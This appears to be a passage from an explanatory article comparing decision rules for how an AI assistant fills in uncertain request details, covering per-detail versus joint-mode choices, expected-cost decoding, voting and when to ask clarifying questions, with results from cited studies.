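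The 2010 experiments covered 12 datasets, each cut down to at most ten labels. Binary relevance had the lowest all-correct rate of the five methods on 11 of them. The largest difference was on a film dataset, where it got every label right 5.4% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a probabilistic chain. Dembczyński and colleagues also compared the greedy search with the complete one, using identically trained chains. The complete search had a higher all-correct rate on ten datasets, by at most 1.7 percentage points. With ten or fewer details, an assistant may therefore gain most of the benefit by taking its earlier choices into account, and little more by checking every combination.

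Modeling the joint distribution also lets the assistant use either rule, because it can sum the joint probabilities to get the marginal ones. On artificial data with three strongly dependent labels, the probabilistic chain matched binary relevance on Hamming loss when it chose the most probable value for each label separately. When it chose the most probable combination instead, it got all three labels right 39.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for binary relevance.

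### Impossible paths

Models of hidden sequences pose the same choice. In a *hidden Markov model*, each hidden state depends directly only on the one before it.

Suppose an assistant is working out where a traveller wants to sleep on two successive nights. The probabilities are 0.4 for Milan then Venice, 0.3 for Rome then Naples, and 0.3 for Rome then Florence. If the assistant picks the most probable town for each night separately, it chooses Rome (0.6) and then Venice (0.4). That plan is impossible if there is no connection from Rome to Venice that day. *Quick Adaptive Ternary Segmentation* (2023) describes impossible results like this as an important drawback of choosing the best state at each step.

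The *Viterbi algorithm* finds the most probable complete path instead. For every town the traveller could be in on a given night, it keeps only the most probable route that ends there, then extends those routes to the next night. It can discard the others because the next town depends only on the current one, so a less probable route to the same town can't become the more probable one later. At the end, it picks the most probable remaining route, here Milan then Venice. A single forbidden move makes a path's probability zero, so the chosen path can't contain one.

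The algorithm also saves a great deal of work. Twenty nights in any of six towns allow about 3.7 quadrillion paths, but the algorithm needs only 684 comparisons of a town with a possible next town. The saving depends on the details forming a sequence in which only neighbours are directly linked. The extras on the budget trip don't fit that pattern, because the budget links all three. An assistant could still use the algorithm if it kept track of the money spent so far, but it would also have to track anything else that links distant details.

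*Branch-and-bound method for calculating Viterbi path in triplet Markov models* (2025) notes that the most probable path often lacks accuracy, and it can do poorly when several paths are about equally probable. *Advanced posterior analyses of hidden Markov models* (2025) reviews a hybrid that scores each path by a weighted sum of the logarithm of its joint probability and the logarithms of its marginal probabilities. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so even a small weight on the joint probability excludes every impossible path. On the trip with four possible extras, this hybrid would select all four unless the joint probability had more than about 91% of the weight.

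### Winners that nobody voted for

When a group votes on linked questions one at a time, the winning combination can be one that nobody voted for, like the all-Democratic slate in the three-voter example. Brams and colleagues explain this by distinguishing *coherent* support, which comes from people who voted for the whole combination, and *incoherent* support, which comes from people who agreed with most of its parts.

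They show that counting votes office by office amounts to a points system. With three offices, a ballot gives three points to the combination it names, one point to any combination that differs in one office, minus one if two offices differ, and minus three if all three do. In the example, the all-Democratic slate receives one point from each of the three voters, for a total of three. Each combination that a voter chose receives three points from that voter and minus one from each of the other two, for a total of one. The slate wins because it differs from every voter's choice in only one office, just as the trip with all three extras always gets only one extra wrong.

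When voters decide two yes-or-no questions separately by majority, at least one voter must have chosen the winning combination, because any two majorities overlap. But few voters may have chosen it. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18% of members voted for both.

The effect can be more extreme. Brams and colleagues imagine 11 voters filling four offices. Three voters choose all Republicans. The other eight each choose three Democrats and one Republican, with two of them choosing the Republican for each office. Democrats win every office by six votes to five, although nobody votes for four Democrats and the most popular combination is four Republicans. But electing that combination would give no Democrats to the eight voters who wanted three, so the example doesn't clearly support counting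 whole combinations.

The most common combination of choices can have very little support. In 1990, voters in Los Angeles county decided 28 statewide propositions, and none of about 1.8 million ballots matched the combination that won there. Brams and colleagues don't find this surprising, because 28 yes-or-no questions allow more than 268 million combinations. The most common ballot, cast by 1.75% of voters, was blank on all 28 propositions, and the next most common, cast by 1.72%, was "no" on all of them. If the county had adopted the most common ballot that took a position, it would have rejected all 28 propositions, including the 11 that more people voted for than against.

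### The cost of checking every combination

Each extra yes-or-no detail doubles the number of combinations. Dembczyński and colleagues put the practical limit for a complete search at about 15 yes-or-no labels, or 32,768 combinations. Thirty would produce more than a billion. Computers have become faster since 2010, but doubling the speed allows only one more detail.

Many requests, such as the phone tasks in iPrefBench, leave only about three choices open and stay well below that limit. The number of options per choice can matter more than the number of choices. An assistant choosing one flight, one hotel and one restaurant from 200 of each faces eight million combinations.

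The assistant doesn't always have to examine every combination. Adding a detail to a partial combination never raises its probability, so once the assistant has found a complete combination with a probability of 0.33, it can drop every partial one below 0.33. For the greedy search that started with the third night, the only alternative left to check at the first step is "no third night", at 0.35, which leads straight to flight and hotel. *Branch-and-bound* methods use this idea and still guarantee the best answer, though in the worst case they save little work.

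*Beam search* gives up the guarantee for speed by keeping only a fixed number of the most probable partial combinations at each step. *Asymptotic consistency and order specification for logistic classifier chains in multi-label learning* (2016) points out that keeping one is the greedy method, while keeping an unlimited number is a complete search. On the budget trip, keeping two is enough to find the joint mode from any starting point. *Tree-Based Dynamic Classifier Chains* (2021) lists beam search among the methods that considerably speed up the search for the most probable set of labels.

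Another option is to draw complete combinations at random, according to their probabilities, and keep the most probable one drawn. *Efficient Monte Carlo Methods for Multi-Dimensional Learning with Classifier Chains* (2012) uses random sampling for this search and for finding a good order for the chain. Ten draws would include the joint mode of the budget trip 98.7% of the time. Sampling is less reliable when the probability is spread over many combinations. If the joint mode has a probability of 0.001, 1,000 draws miss it more than a third of the time.

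Poggia and Read adapted Monte Carlo tree search, best known from the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to search for the most probable combination of labels. The method divides its effort between branches that have scored well and branches it has rarely tried. They allowed each method 1,000 iterations on datasets with up to 27 labels, and theirs ranked second on both the exact-match score and the share of correct labels. Approximate searches therefore make the joint rule practical for longer lists of details, though the assistant can't be certain it has found the most probable combination.

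### No credit for coming close

Subset 0/1 loss is severe, and a faster search doesn't change that. A trip with one wrong seat counts as the same failure as a trip to the wrong city on the wrong day. Waegeman and colleagues concede that the loss may seem "overly stringent", especially with many labels, because it barely distinguishes an almost correct answer from a completely wrong one.

The problem grows with the number of details, even when they are unrelated and the two rules agree. Suppose a request leaves 20 independent details open and the assistant is 90% sure of each. If one wrong detail counts as failure, even the best method fails on about 88% of such requests, although it gets 18 of the 20 details right on average.

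## The case for choosing the combination with the lowest expected cost

The per-detail rule is best for a user who minds every wrong detail equally, and the joint rule is best for a user who considers any mistake a complete failure. Most people probably fall somewhere in between. Under the expected-cost rule, the assistant starts from how bad each mistake would be for the user. The other two rules are special cases of this one.

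### One formula for both rules

Suppose the assistant chooses interpretation a, but the user wants interpretation y. Write C(a, y) for the cost to the user. The assistant doesn't know y, so it averages over everything the user might want:

expected cost of a = sum over all y of P(y) × C(a, y)

It then chooses the a with the lowest expected cost. Nguyen, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2020) derive the familiar rules from this formula in *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers*. The formula gives the per-detail rule when the cost C is Hamming loss, and the joint rule when C is subset 0/1 loss.

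The formula also works when the two possible mistakes have different costs. Suppose that leaving out an extra the user wanted has cost u, and including one the user did not want has cost v. If the marginal probability that the user wants the extra is p, the assistant should include it when p × u > (1 − p) × v, or equivalently when p > v/(u + v). This threshold is one half when the costs are equal, and one quarter when an omission is three times as bad as an unwanted extra. The assistant can still settle each detail separately, but it no longer always picks the more probable value.

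Nguyen and colleagues point out that marginal probabilities are enough for any cost that is a sum of separate costs for each detail. For other costs, the assistant needs information about combinations of details, and in the extreme case the whole joint distribution.

### All the museums or just one

Suppose a user asks for museum tickets in a city with five museums. The assistant must settle five yes-or-no details, one for each museum. It thinks the user wants either all five, with probability 0.20, or exactly one, with probability 0.16 for each museum. The marginal probability that the user wants a given museum is therefore 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36.

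| Tickets bought | Average number of wrong details | Chance that everything is right | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 0% | No |
| One museum | 2.08 | 16% | Yes |
| All five museums | 3.20 | 20% | Yes |

Under the joint rule, the assistant buys tickets for all five museums, and four of them are unwanted 80% of the time. Under the per-detail rule, it buys no tickets, because each museum is more likely unwanted than wanted. That gives the fewest wrong details on average, but anyone who asks for museum tickets wants at least one.

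Buying a ticket for one museum averages 0.28 more mistakes than buying nothing. One museum is still the best choice if the incoherence of an empty booking, apart from any wrong details, bothers the user more than 0.28 times as much as one wrong ticket, which is a low threshold.

The same choice is best under a cost that doesn't include coherence. Suppose the cost counts each wrong detail, plus a fixed amount F if any detail is wrong. The expected costs are then 1.80 + F for no tickets, 2.08 + 0.84F for one museum and 3.20 + 0.80F for all five, the joint mode. One museum is best when F is between 1.75 and 28. The joint mode is best only for a user who minds an imperfect result at least 28 times as much as one wrong ticket.

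The answer can change again if one mistake is worse than the other. If the tickets are refundable and the museums often sell out, a missing ticket may be much worse than an unwanted one. Once it is more than 0.64/0.36 (about 1.78) times as bad, the assistant should buy all five.

### Why the most probable output can be a poor one

In the museum example, the joint mode is far from the interpretations that hold the other 80% of the probability. Researchers found that this problem is more extreme in machine translation, because a language model spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible sentences.

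Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation and used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty. The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while ordinary beam search scored 30.3. Beam search failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and those failures kept its output usable.

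Every extra word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so long translations are at a disadvantage. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they ruled out very short translations, the search often returned ones that were still much too short.

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, but Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put more of the blame on the rule for choosing an output. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from their models and found that these resembled human translations fairly well in length and choice of words. Some sentences produced an empty translation, but only about once in 1,000 draws. The probability was spread very thinly across possible translations for news-style German and English text, and even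 more thinly for Nepali and Sinhala, where all 1,000 draws together covered less than 1% of it on average. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the most probable translation was "essentially arbitrary". *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that researchers should judge a model by its whole distribution, but examines what causes bad modes and whether searching for a probable output can still be useful.

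These translation systems were far weaker than current language models, and their bias towards short outputs doesn't apply to a fixed list of details, where every interpretation has the same number of parts. The bias could return if the assistant also decides how many things to book, such as the stops on a tour. The problem of probability being spread thinly is more general. With many uncertain details, even the most probable interpretation may be very unlikely, and its small lead over the others is a weak reason to choose it.

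### Choosing the sample closest to the rest

The usual way to apply the expected-cost rule to a language model is *minimum Bayes risk decoding*. The developer samples several complete outputs from the model, measures each one's distance from the others, and keeps the one with the lowest average distance. The distance serves as the cost, and the samples represent the things the user might want.

Suppose the assistant draws 25 interpretations of the museum request and they match the probabilities exactly. Five samples contain all five museums, and each museum appears alone in four samples. A sample with one museum differs in four details from each of the five full sets and in two details from each of the 16 samples that name a different museum. Its differences total 20 + 32 = 52, an average of 2.08 across the 25 samples. A sample with all five museums differs in four details from each of the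 20 single-museum samples, an average of 3.20. The assistant therefore chooses one museum. It never considers buying nothing, because none of the samples contains that option.

A practical advantage of choosing among the model's samples is that if they are all coherent, the chosen one is too, so nobody has to decide how heavily to penalize incoherence.

Early results in translation were mixed. Eikema and Aziz used 30 samples and METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations. On test sentences, minimum Bayes risk scored higher than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala (an average of 26.0 against 24.3) but lower for German (34.4 against 37.1). Later work on general-purpose models was more favourable. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, used a second language model to judge how well each sample agreed with the others.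 On two standard tests of instruction following, this did substantially better than greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at each step. It also did better than having a judge rate each sample separately and keeping the best.

The result depends heavily on how the developer measures distance. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give the example of a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The prompt requires either a list of steps or a draft email requesting a replacement, but not both. Standard minimum Bayes risk chose a sample that mixed the two, which scored well because it partly resembled both kinds of reply. Choosing among samples therefore doesn't guarantee coherence if some samples are incoherent.

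To see how often this happens, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of replies, each containing several kinds, such as paragraphs, lists and tables. They checked whether the reply the method chose was also the one it would have chosen from replies of that kind alone. This was true in 36% of cases with one common similarity measure and 48% with another.

They then tried several remedies. One leaves out comparisons between replies that are very different. It raised the win rate against GPT-4o on single-turn MT-Bench questions from 76.3% to 90.0% but slightly lowered results on the other two tests. Another remedy sorts the replies into groups and chooses within the largest group. This improved results on all three tests by 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points. A language model decided which replies won, and such judges have biases. For the museum tickets, sorting would put the one-museum samples in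 a group with 80% of the probability, and the assistant would choose from that group.

Sampling is also bad at catching rare but serious harms. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a user who wants a restaurant has a severe nut allergy. If the assistant draws 20 interpretations, there is an 82% chance that none of them includes the allergy, in which case the assistant gives it no weight. The full formula would multiply that 1% by a very high cost. An assistant that relies on samples therefore needs a separate check for such dangers.

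### Voting on each detail or on the whole

An assistant can also combine its samples by voting. Voting on each detail separately estimates the per-detail choice, while voting on whole interpretations estimates the joint mode.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, compared these methods on questions with several correct answers. They drew 20 samples for each question from four language models. The table shows the average number of wrong items per question, counting both missing and unwanted ones:

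| Model | Most common whole answer | Sample closest to the rest | Majority vote on each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.856 | 0.838 | 0.729 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.692 | 0.674 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.563 | 0.551 | 0.525 |

Voting on each item separately did best every time, as the theory predicts for a score that counts wrong items. Its advantage was largest when the samples disagreed most. On the F1 score, which rewards finding the right items without adding wrong ones, it beat the most common whole answer by at most 0.017.

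Voting on each item can also produce an answer that no sample contains. Tomov and colleagues give the example of asking which oceans border the United States. If the samples are "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian", no ocean has a majority, so the combined answer is empty. They consider this useful because the model gives no answer when its uncertainty is too high. That makes sense for a factual question, but an assistant that silently bought no museum tickets would have failed, although it could take the empty result as a reason to ask the user.

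Voting on whole combinations avoids this problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested both kinds of vote with groups of 50 classifier chains. Whole-combination voting raised the all-correct rate from 25.1% to 33.4% on Flags, a dataset with seven labels, and from 66.9% to 71.0% on Scene. The share of wrong labels hardly increased on either dataset, and on Scene it stayed at about 8.8%.

The method needs enough voters to agree on a complete answer, and with many labels the votes scatter. On a dataset with 174 labels, none of the methods ever got every label right.

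### Scores between the two extremes

If neither Hamming loss nor subset 0/1 loss describes what users care about, one option is to use a loss function between the two. Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues (2020) propose two ways to do this in *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions*.

In the first, an answer with a share x of its details right gets a credit of x to the power α, and the loss is one minus that credit. This is Hamming loss when α = 1, and it approaches subset 0/1 loss as α grows. An answer with four out of five details right gets a credit of 0.80 when α is 1, 0.64 when α is 2 and about 0.11 when α is 10.

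The second gives credit for the share of groups of k details that are entirely right. With k = 2, five details form ten pairs. If four of the details are right, six of the pairs are right, so the credit is 0.60. Setting k to 1 gives Hamming loss, and setting it to the total number of details gives subset 0/1 loss.

An intermediate score doesn't necessarily lead to an intermediate choice. For the museum tickets, buying nothing is best when k is 1, 2 or 3, and buying all five is best when k is 4 or 5, so buying for just one museum is never best. The first method also switches directly from nothing to all five, when α reaches about 6.2. But under the fixed penalty for an imperfect result, which also depends only on the number of mistakes, buying for one museum is best over a wide range. The best choice therefore depends on the exact shape of the cost as well as how strict it is.

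Lember and Koloydenko's hybrids of marginal and joint probability, developed for hidden sequences, give different results. With the weighted logarithms described earlier, putting any weight on the joint probability rules out buying nothing. The assistant then chooses one museum unless the joint probability has more than about 91% of the weight.

In simulations, *Advanced posterior analyses of hidden Markov models* found that such hybrids can get most of the benefit of both rules. A small weight on the joint probability made the chosen sequence much more probable while barely reducing the share of correct states. A large weight kept the sequence almost as probable as the joint mode but made it noticeably more accurate. The paper suggests plotting accuracy against joint probability and picking the weight where a line at 45 degrees meets the curve, which was 0.461 in one example. This method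 balances the two statistical scores sensibly, but it doesn't account for how much a user would mind each mistake.

Another compromise is to choose the sequence with the most neighbouring pairs expected to be right. Lember and Koloydenko showed that this method can return an impossible sequence even when choosing one state at a time gives a possible one, and this happened often in their experiments. Accounting for some of the links between details therefore does not guarantee a coherent result.

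### Assistance games

An *assistance game* extends the expected-cost rule from a single choice to a whole interaction. A person and an agent both work towards the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. The agent assigns a probability to each possible goal, updates these probabilities based on what the person says and does, and takes the action with the best expected result. Asking a question is one of the possible actions and has its own cost.

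*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with an agent that shops for cake ingredients. In a basic version, the reward is one if the final basket satisfies the goal and zero otherwise. If only one basket would satisfy each possible goal, maximizing this reward is equivalent to minimizing subset 0/1 loss, and an agent that can't ask questions should choose the joint mode.

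Ma and colleagues argue that real goals can change during a conversation. Someone may start with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and later add that it must contain no dairy. Their version lets the list of goals change, and the reward is the number of current goals the agent satisfies. This is closer to counting correct details, so it doesn't penalize ingredients that don't go together unless one of the goals covers how they combine.

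The GOOD method uses a language model to propose complete sets of goals, remove unlikely sets and rank the rest. One version compares the sets two at a time and records each set's wins and losses. Because each candidate is a whole set, the ranking can reflect how well the goals fit together even though the reward does not.

In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the pairwise ranking picked the right answer every time when the 20 candidates included it in several wordings. Asking a model directly for the most likely candidate worked 59–63% of the time. But when the system had to come up with the candidates itself, the pairwise method was right only 33% of the time, no better than a model that simply answered the question. The difficult part was thinking of the right candidate. Any assistant that uses the expected-cost rule has the same limitation, because it can't average over a wish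 it never considered.

Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household robot and coding tasks. In every domain, at least one version matched or beat agents that relied only on the conversation or a summary of it, though it used somewhat more computation. Picking the best version after seeing the results slightly overstates how well the method works, and the tests used language models to simulate the users and for most of the judging. The differences were larger for the robot and coding tasks than for groceries, where many different baskets were acceptable.

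### When nobody knows the costs

The obvious objection to the expected-cost rule is that the assistant seldom knows how bad a mistake would be. A user who asks for museum tickets doesn't specify a penalty for each mistake, and a developer who makes up the penalties may get them badly wrong. The mixed replies about the router show that a poorly chosen measure can produce a poor result.

The other rules also rely on a guess about the user, because each one assumes a particular cost. The joint rule assumes an all-or-nothing cost, which is probably a worse guess for most people.

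Some costs are also fairly easy to find out. The assistant can look up the price of a ticket, whether it is refundable and how soon the museum is likely to sell out. For the rest, it can average over several possible costs, just as it does with possible wishes. Suppose the user is equally likely not to mind an empty booking at all or to mind it as much as one wrong ticket. The average penalty is 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.28, so the assistant should choose one museum. This requires putting all the costs on one scale, which is harder when they include embarrassment or lost time as well as money.

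Sometimes the exact costs hardly matter. Hüllermeier and colleagues give an example with five labels in which the best choice changes three times as k goes from 1 to 5, and all five labels change between k = 3 and k = 4. But the probabilities are spread so evenly that many choices are almost equally good. A calculation from their figures puts the joint mode within 0.008 of the lowest possible loss for every value of k, on a scale from zero to one, so an assistant that chose the joint mode without knowing k would lose very little.

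For the museum tickets, it matters more how mistakes are weighed. If only the number of wrong details counts, buying all five tickets instead of none adds 1.40 mistakes on average. If only a perfect result counts, buying none gives up a 20% chance of success. Choosing one museum is safer when the assistant doesn't know which of these matters to the user, since it adds only 0.28 mistakes in the first case and lowers the chance of success by only four percentage points in the second. If the assistant can ask one question, it could ask whether too many tickets would be worse than too few, instead of asking about the museums.

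## The case for asking before filling everything in

With the per-detail, joint and expected-cost rules, the assistant chooses using only what it already knows. On the budget trip, this gives it at most a 35% chance of booking exactly what the user wants. If it asked "Which of the three extras would you give up?", the answer would settle the flight, the hotel and the third night at once. Links between details make guessing harder, but they also make asking more useful because one answer can replace several guesses.

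### Measuring what a question is worth

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. For a set of interpretations y, the entropy is

H = −(sum over all y of P(y) × log₂ P(y))

The three interpretations of the budget trip, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, have an entropy of 1.58 bits. The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

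Suppose the assistant asks only whether the user wants the direct flight. The user has a 32% chance of saying no, which leaves no uncertainty because the trip must then include the other two extras. The user has a 68% chance of saying yes, which leaves two almost equally likely trips and about one bit of uncertainty. On average, the question reduces the uncertainty from 1.58 bits to 0.68 bits, so it provides 0.90 bits of information.

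The table compares the possible questions, assuming that the assistant then books the most probable remaining trip:

| Question | Expected information gain (bits) | Chance that everything is right | Average number of wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35% | 1.30 |
| Do you want the direct flight? | 0.90 | 67% | 0.66 |
| Do you want the central hotel? | 0.91 | 68% | 0.64 |
| Do you want the third night? | 0.93 | 68% | 0.64 |
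| Which of the three would you give up? | 1.58 | 100% | 0 |

If the extras were unrelated but had the same marginal probabilities, the assistant would start with 2.75 bits of uncertainty. Asking about the flight would still remove 0.90 bits, but 1.85 would remain because the answer wouldn't help predict the hotel or the third night.

To choose a question, an assistant can follow these steps:

1. List the plausible interpretations and give each one a probability.
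2. List some possible questions, and work out how likely each answer to each question is.
3. For each answer, remove the interpretations it rules out and rescale the others so that they add up to one. If users sometimes answer carelessly, multiply each interpretation's probability by the chance that someone who wanted it would give that answer, then rescale.
4. Calculate the entropy that remains after each answer, take the weighted average, and subtract it from the starting entropy.
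5. Ask the question with the largest gain, update the probabilities, and repeat until no remaining question is worth the interruption.

Choosing a question by information gain can lead to the wrong one, because information gain treats all uncertainty as equally important. In the museum example, the user wants either all five museums, with probability 0.20, or exactly one, with probability 0.16 for each. "Do you want to visit the first museum?" yields 0.94 bits, while "All of them, or just one?" yields only 0.72. But if the assistant then buys the better of the two sensible options, one ticket or all five, the first question lowers the average number of wrong details from 2.08 to 1.60, and the second lowers it to 1.28. The second question is better because it keeps the assistant from buying five tickets for someone who wants one, which is the worst mistake.

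When the assistant can estimate costs, it should therefore compare questions by

value of a question = lowest expected cost now − average lowest expected cost after the answer

The assistant should ask a question only if the answer is expected to help the user more than being asked would inconvenience them. A question doesn't help if every answer would lead to the same booking.

### Learning which preferences go together

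These calculations need a joint distribution, but an assistant has little information about a new user. CAPE, the method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), learns one from other users' complete profiles, which record how they like responses written, for example formally, with humour or with real-world examples. It summarizes each user in a hidden variable and treats the preferences as independent once that variable is known. Each answer a user gives updates the hidden variable, which updates the predictions for all the other preferences, including those the assistant never asks about. CAPE asks next about formal definitions if a user firmly rejects a conversational tone, and about humour if the user likes that tone.

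Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions. Each simulated user cared about only two to four preferences, and the assistant could ask five questions. A score of 0 meant the response fitted the user no better than a generic one, and 100 meant it fitted as well as one written with the user's full profile. CAPE averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for a much larger model trained to ask questions through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

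An assistant that asked nothing and used the average preferences of all users scored about 75.5. CAPE asked five questions and scored only about five points higher, while the reinforcement-learning model scored lower than the assistant that asked nothing. On the math problems, the reinforcement-learning model asked every user the same questions.

Knowing the links between preferences mattered more than choosing the best question. When Bose and colleagues removed the links from CAPE, asking more questions barely improved on using the average preferences. When they kept the links but chose questions at random, CAPE needed only about one extra question to do as well as the full version.

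### Alternatives to a question

The assistant can also show the user two or three complete interpretations. On the budget trip, it could offer "flight and hotel", "flight and third night" or "neither". The user's answer provides the full 1.58 bits, because "neither" leaves only one possibility. Each option is a complete trip, so the assistant can check that it is coherent before showing it.

The options can help even if none is exactly right. In the earlier example with four possible extras and no budget limit, the per-detail rule resulted in 1.44 mistakes on average. If the assistant offers a bare trip and a trip with all four extras, and the user picks the closer one, the average falls to 0.64. Only 36% of users would see exactly the trip they want, but for the others the closer option would differ by one extra. The options should differ substantially, and the most probable interpretations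 may be too similar.

The assistant can also use *adaptive defaults*, filling in every detail provisionally and revising the others whenever the user settles one. A website that sells custom-built computers could select a larger power supply after the buyer chooses a powerful graphics card. The same kind of updating let one correction fix both mistakes on the budget trip. The user decides which details to check but may miss a change to one they have already checked, so the assistant should point it out.

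The easiest alternative is for the assistant to state its assumptions and carry on. The user doesn't have to reply, but does have to notice a wrong assumption while it is still easy to correct.

### What agents do when information is missing

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. They first collected questions that three junior researchers had asked and then reworded after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version added information missing from the first, such as a time period, a technical term or a preference about the answer. Of those 176 first versions, 21% lacked more than one of these types.

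Wen and colleagues then removed the same types of information from benchmark questions. For the vaguest versions, they classified how three agents responded. The ranges cover three benchmarks:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and continued | Showed no awareness of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
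| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Reports on these questions scored 26–65% lower when graded on the needs stated in the full question. Their citations were about as accurate as before, so the reports could look reliable while answering the wrong question. When a question about a drug and bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing only the user's preferences usually lowered scores less than removing the scope or the technical terms.

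Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that had noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the more serious gaps, which would make the comparison unfair. The test also left out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it.

Pu and colleagues built LHAW, a set of 285 tasks with missing information, and let agents question a simulated user who knew what was missing. On tasks that required various software tools, being able to ask raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 47% to 78%, and GPT-5.2's from 42% to 74%. Success meant completing the task in at least one of three attempts. Both models had solved all of these tasks with full instructions, so asking recovered much of the loss but not all.

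Asking was especially useful when more information was missing. When Opus 4.5 could ask, it succeeded on about 74% of tasks with one piece of information removed and about 81% with two removed. Four of the five models showed the same pattern, though the tasks in the two groups may have differed in other ways. The pattern may be because large gaps are easier to notice. Pu and colleagues found that vague wording such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas a complete omission could prompt them to ask.

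The gains varied with the type of work. On simulated office tasks, asking added only four to seven percentage points. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and gained nothing, but it had already solved 79% of the tasks.

### Guidance and training

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) treats misunderstood requests as a safety risk, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes every file. It says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This resembles the test based on a question's value, since an assumption matters most when a different answer would change the action. An earlier version also told the assistant to state its assumptions, according to the blogger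 thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The main changes listed for the August 18, 2026 revision don't concern when to ask (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

Documents like these can affect behaviour through training as well as through instructions. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, and the document plays a "crucial role" in training them.

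Researchers have also trained models to ask questions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, used writing tasks from professionals in 25 fields and hid the procedure and the required format of the result. A small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, could ask a simulated user up to five questions before GPT-4o wrote the final text. The small model earned a reward whenever answering its question required some of the hidden information.

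After this training, the final texts met 65% of the requirements on average, compared with 51% when GPT-4o asked the questions itself. Training the models to imitate example conversations with good questions lowered their scores to 46–47%. The reward is flawed when preferences depend on one another, because a question that uncovers one minor detail gets the same reward as a question that settles three.

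Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask broad questions before specific ones. They took complete profiles of people's tastes in films and removed information piece by piece, starting with the most specific. At each step, a language model wrote a question that would recover the missing piece. A second model learned to ask these questions in reverse order, for example about genres before directors. This order makes sense if a favourite genre helps to predict favourite directors, but it is based on a judgement about which topics are general, not on a calculation of information gain.

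### When a question costs more than it saves

Each question interrupts the user, and later questions tend to add less. Pu and colleagues varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability:

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in average task progress (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
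| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The first 62 additional questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. Those last 80 might be worth asking if the user is waiting to help, but probably not if the user is in a meeting.

Asking a question can also make the result worse. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which 29% of attempts to find out users' preferences produced a response that fitted the user less well than a generic one. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave models planning problems with some of a person's goals missing and had them name every goal without adding any. None of the models asked questions unless told to. Asking raised the share of block-stacking problems in which Gemma 4 named exactly the right goals from 13% to 42%, but lowered Qwen3.5's share on problems about rovers from 52% to 37%. Both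 models added unwanted goals more often after asking. Another language model played the person and sometimes gave misleading answers, so the test may understate the value of asking a real person.

An assistant that asks about details one at a time can miss a conflict between the details. If it asks about the flight, the hotel and the third night separately, without mentioning the budget, the user might say yes to all three because each is attractive on its own. The assistant would then have apparent approval for a trip the user can't afford. Asking "Which would you give up?" avoids this because it tells the user that they can't have all three.

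Sometimes the user has no answer yet. The researchers who took part in Wen and colleagues' study often supplied missing information only after they had seen a report that fell short. A quick draft or a few complete options may then work better than a question. The assistant can draft an itinerary to learn what the user wants, but it shouldn't buy a non-refundable ticket for that purpose.

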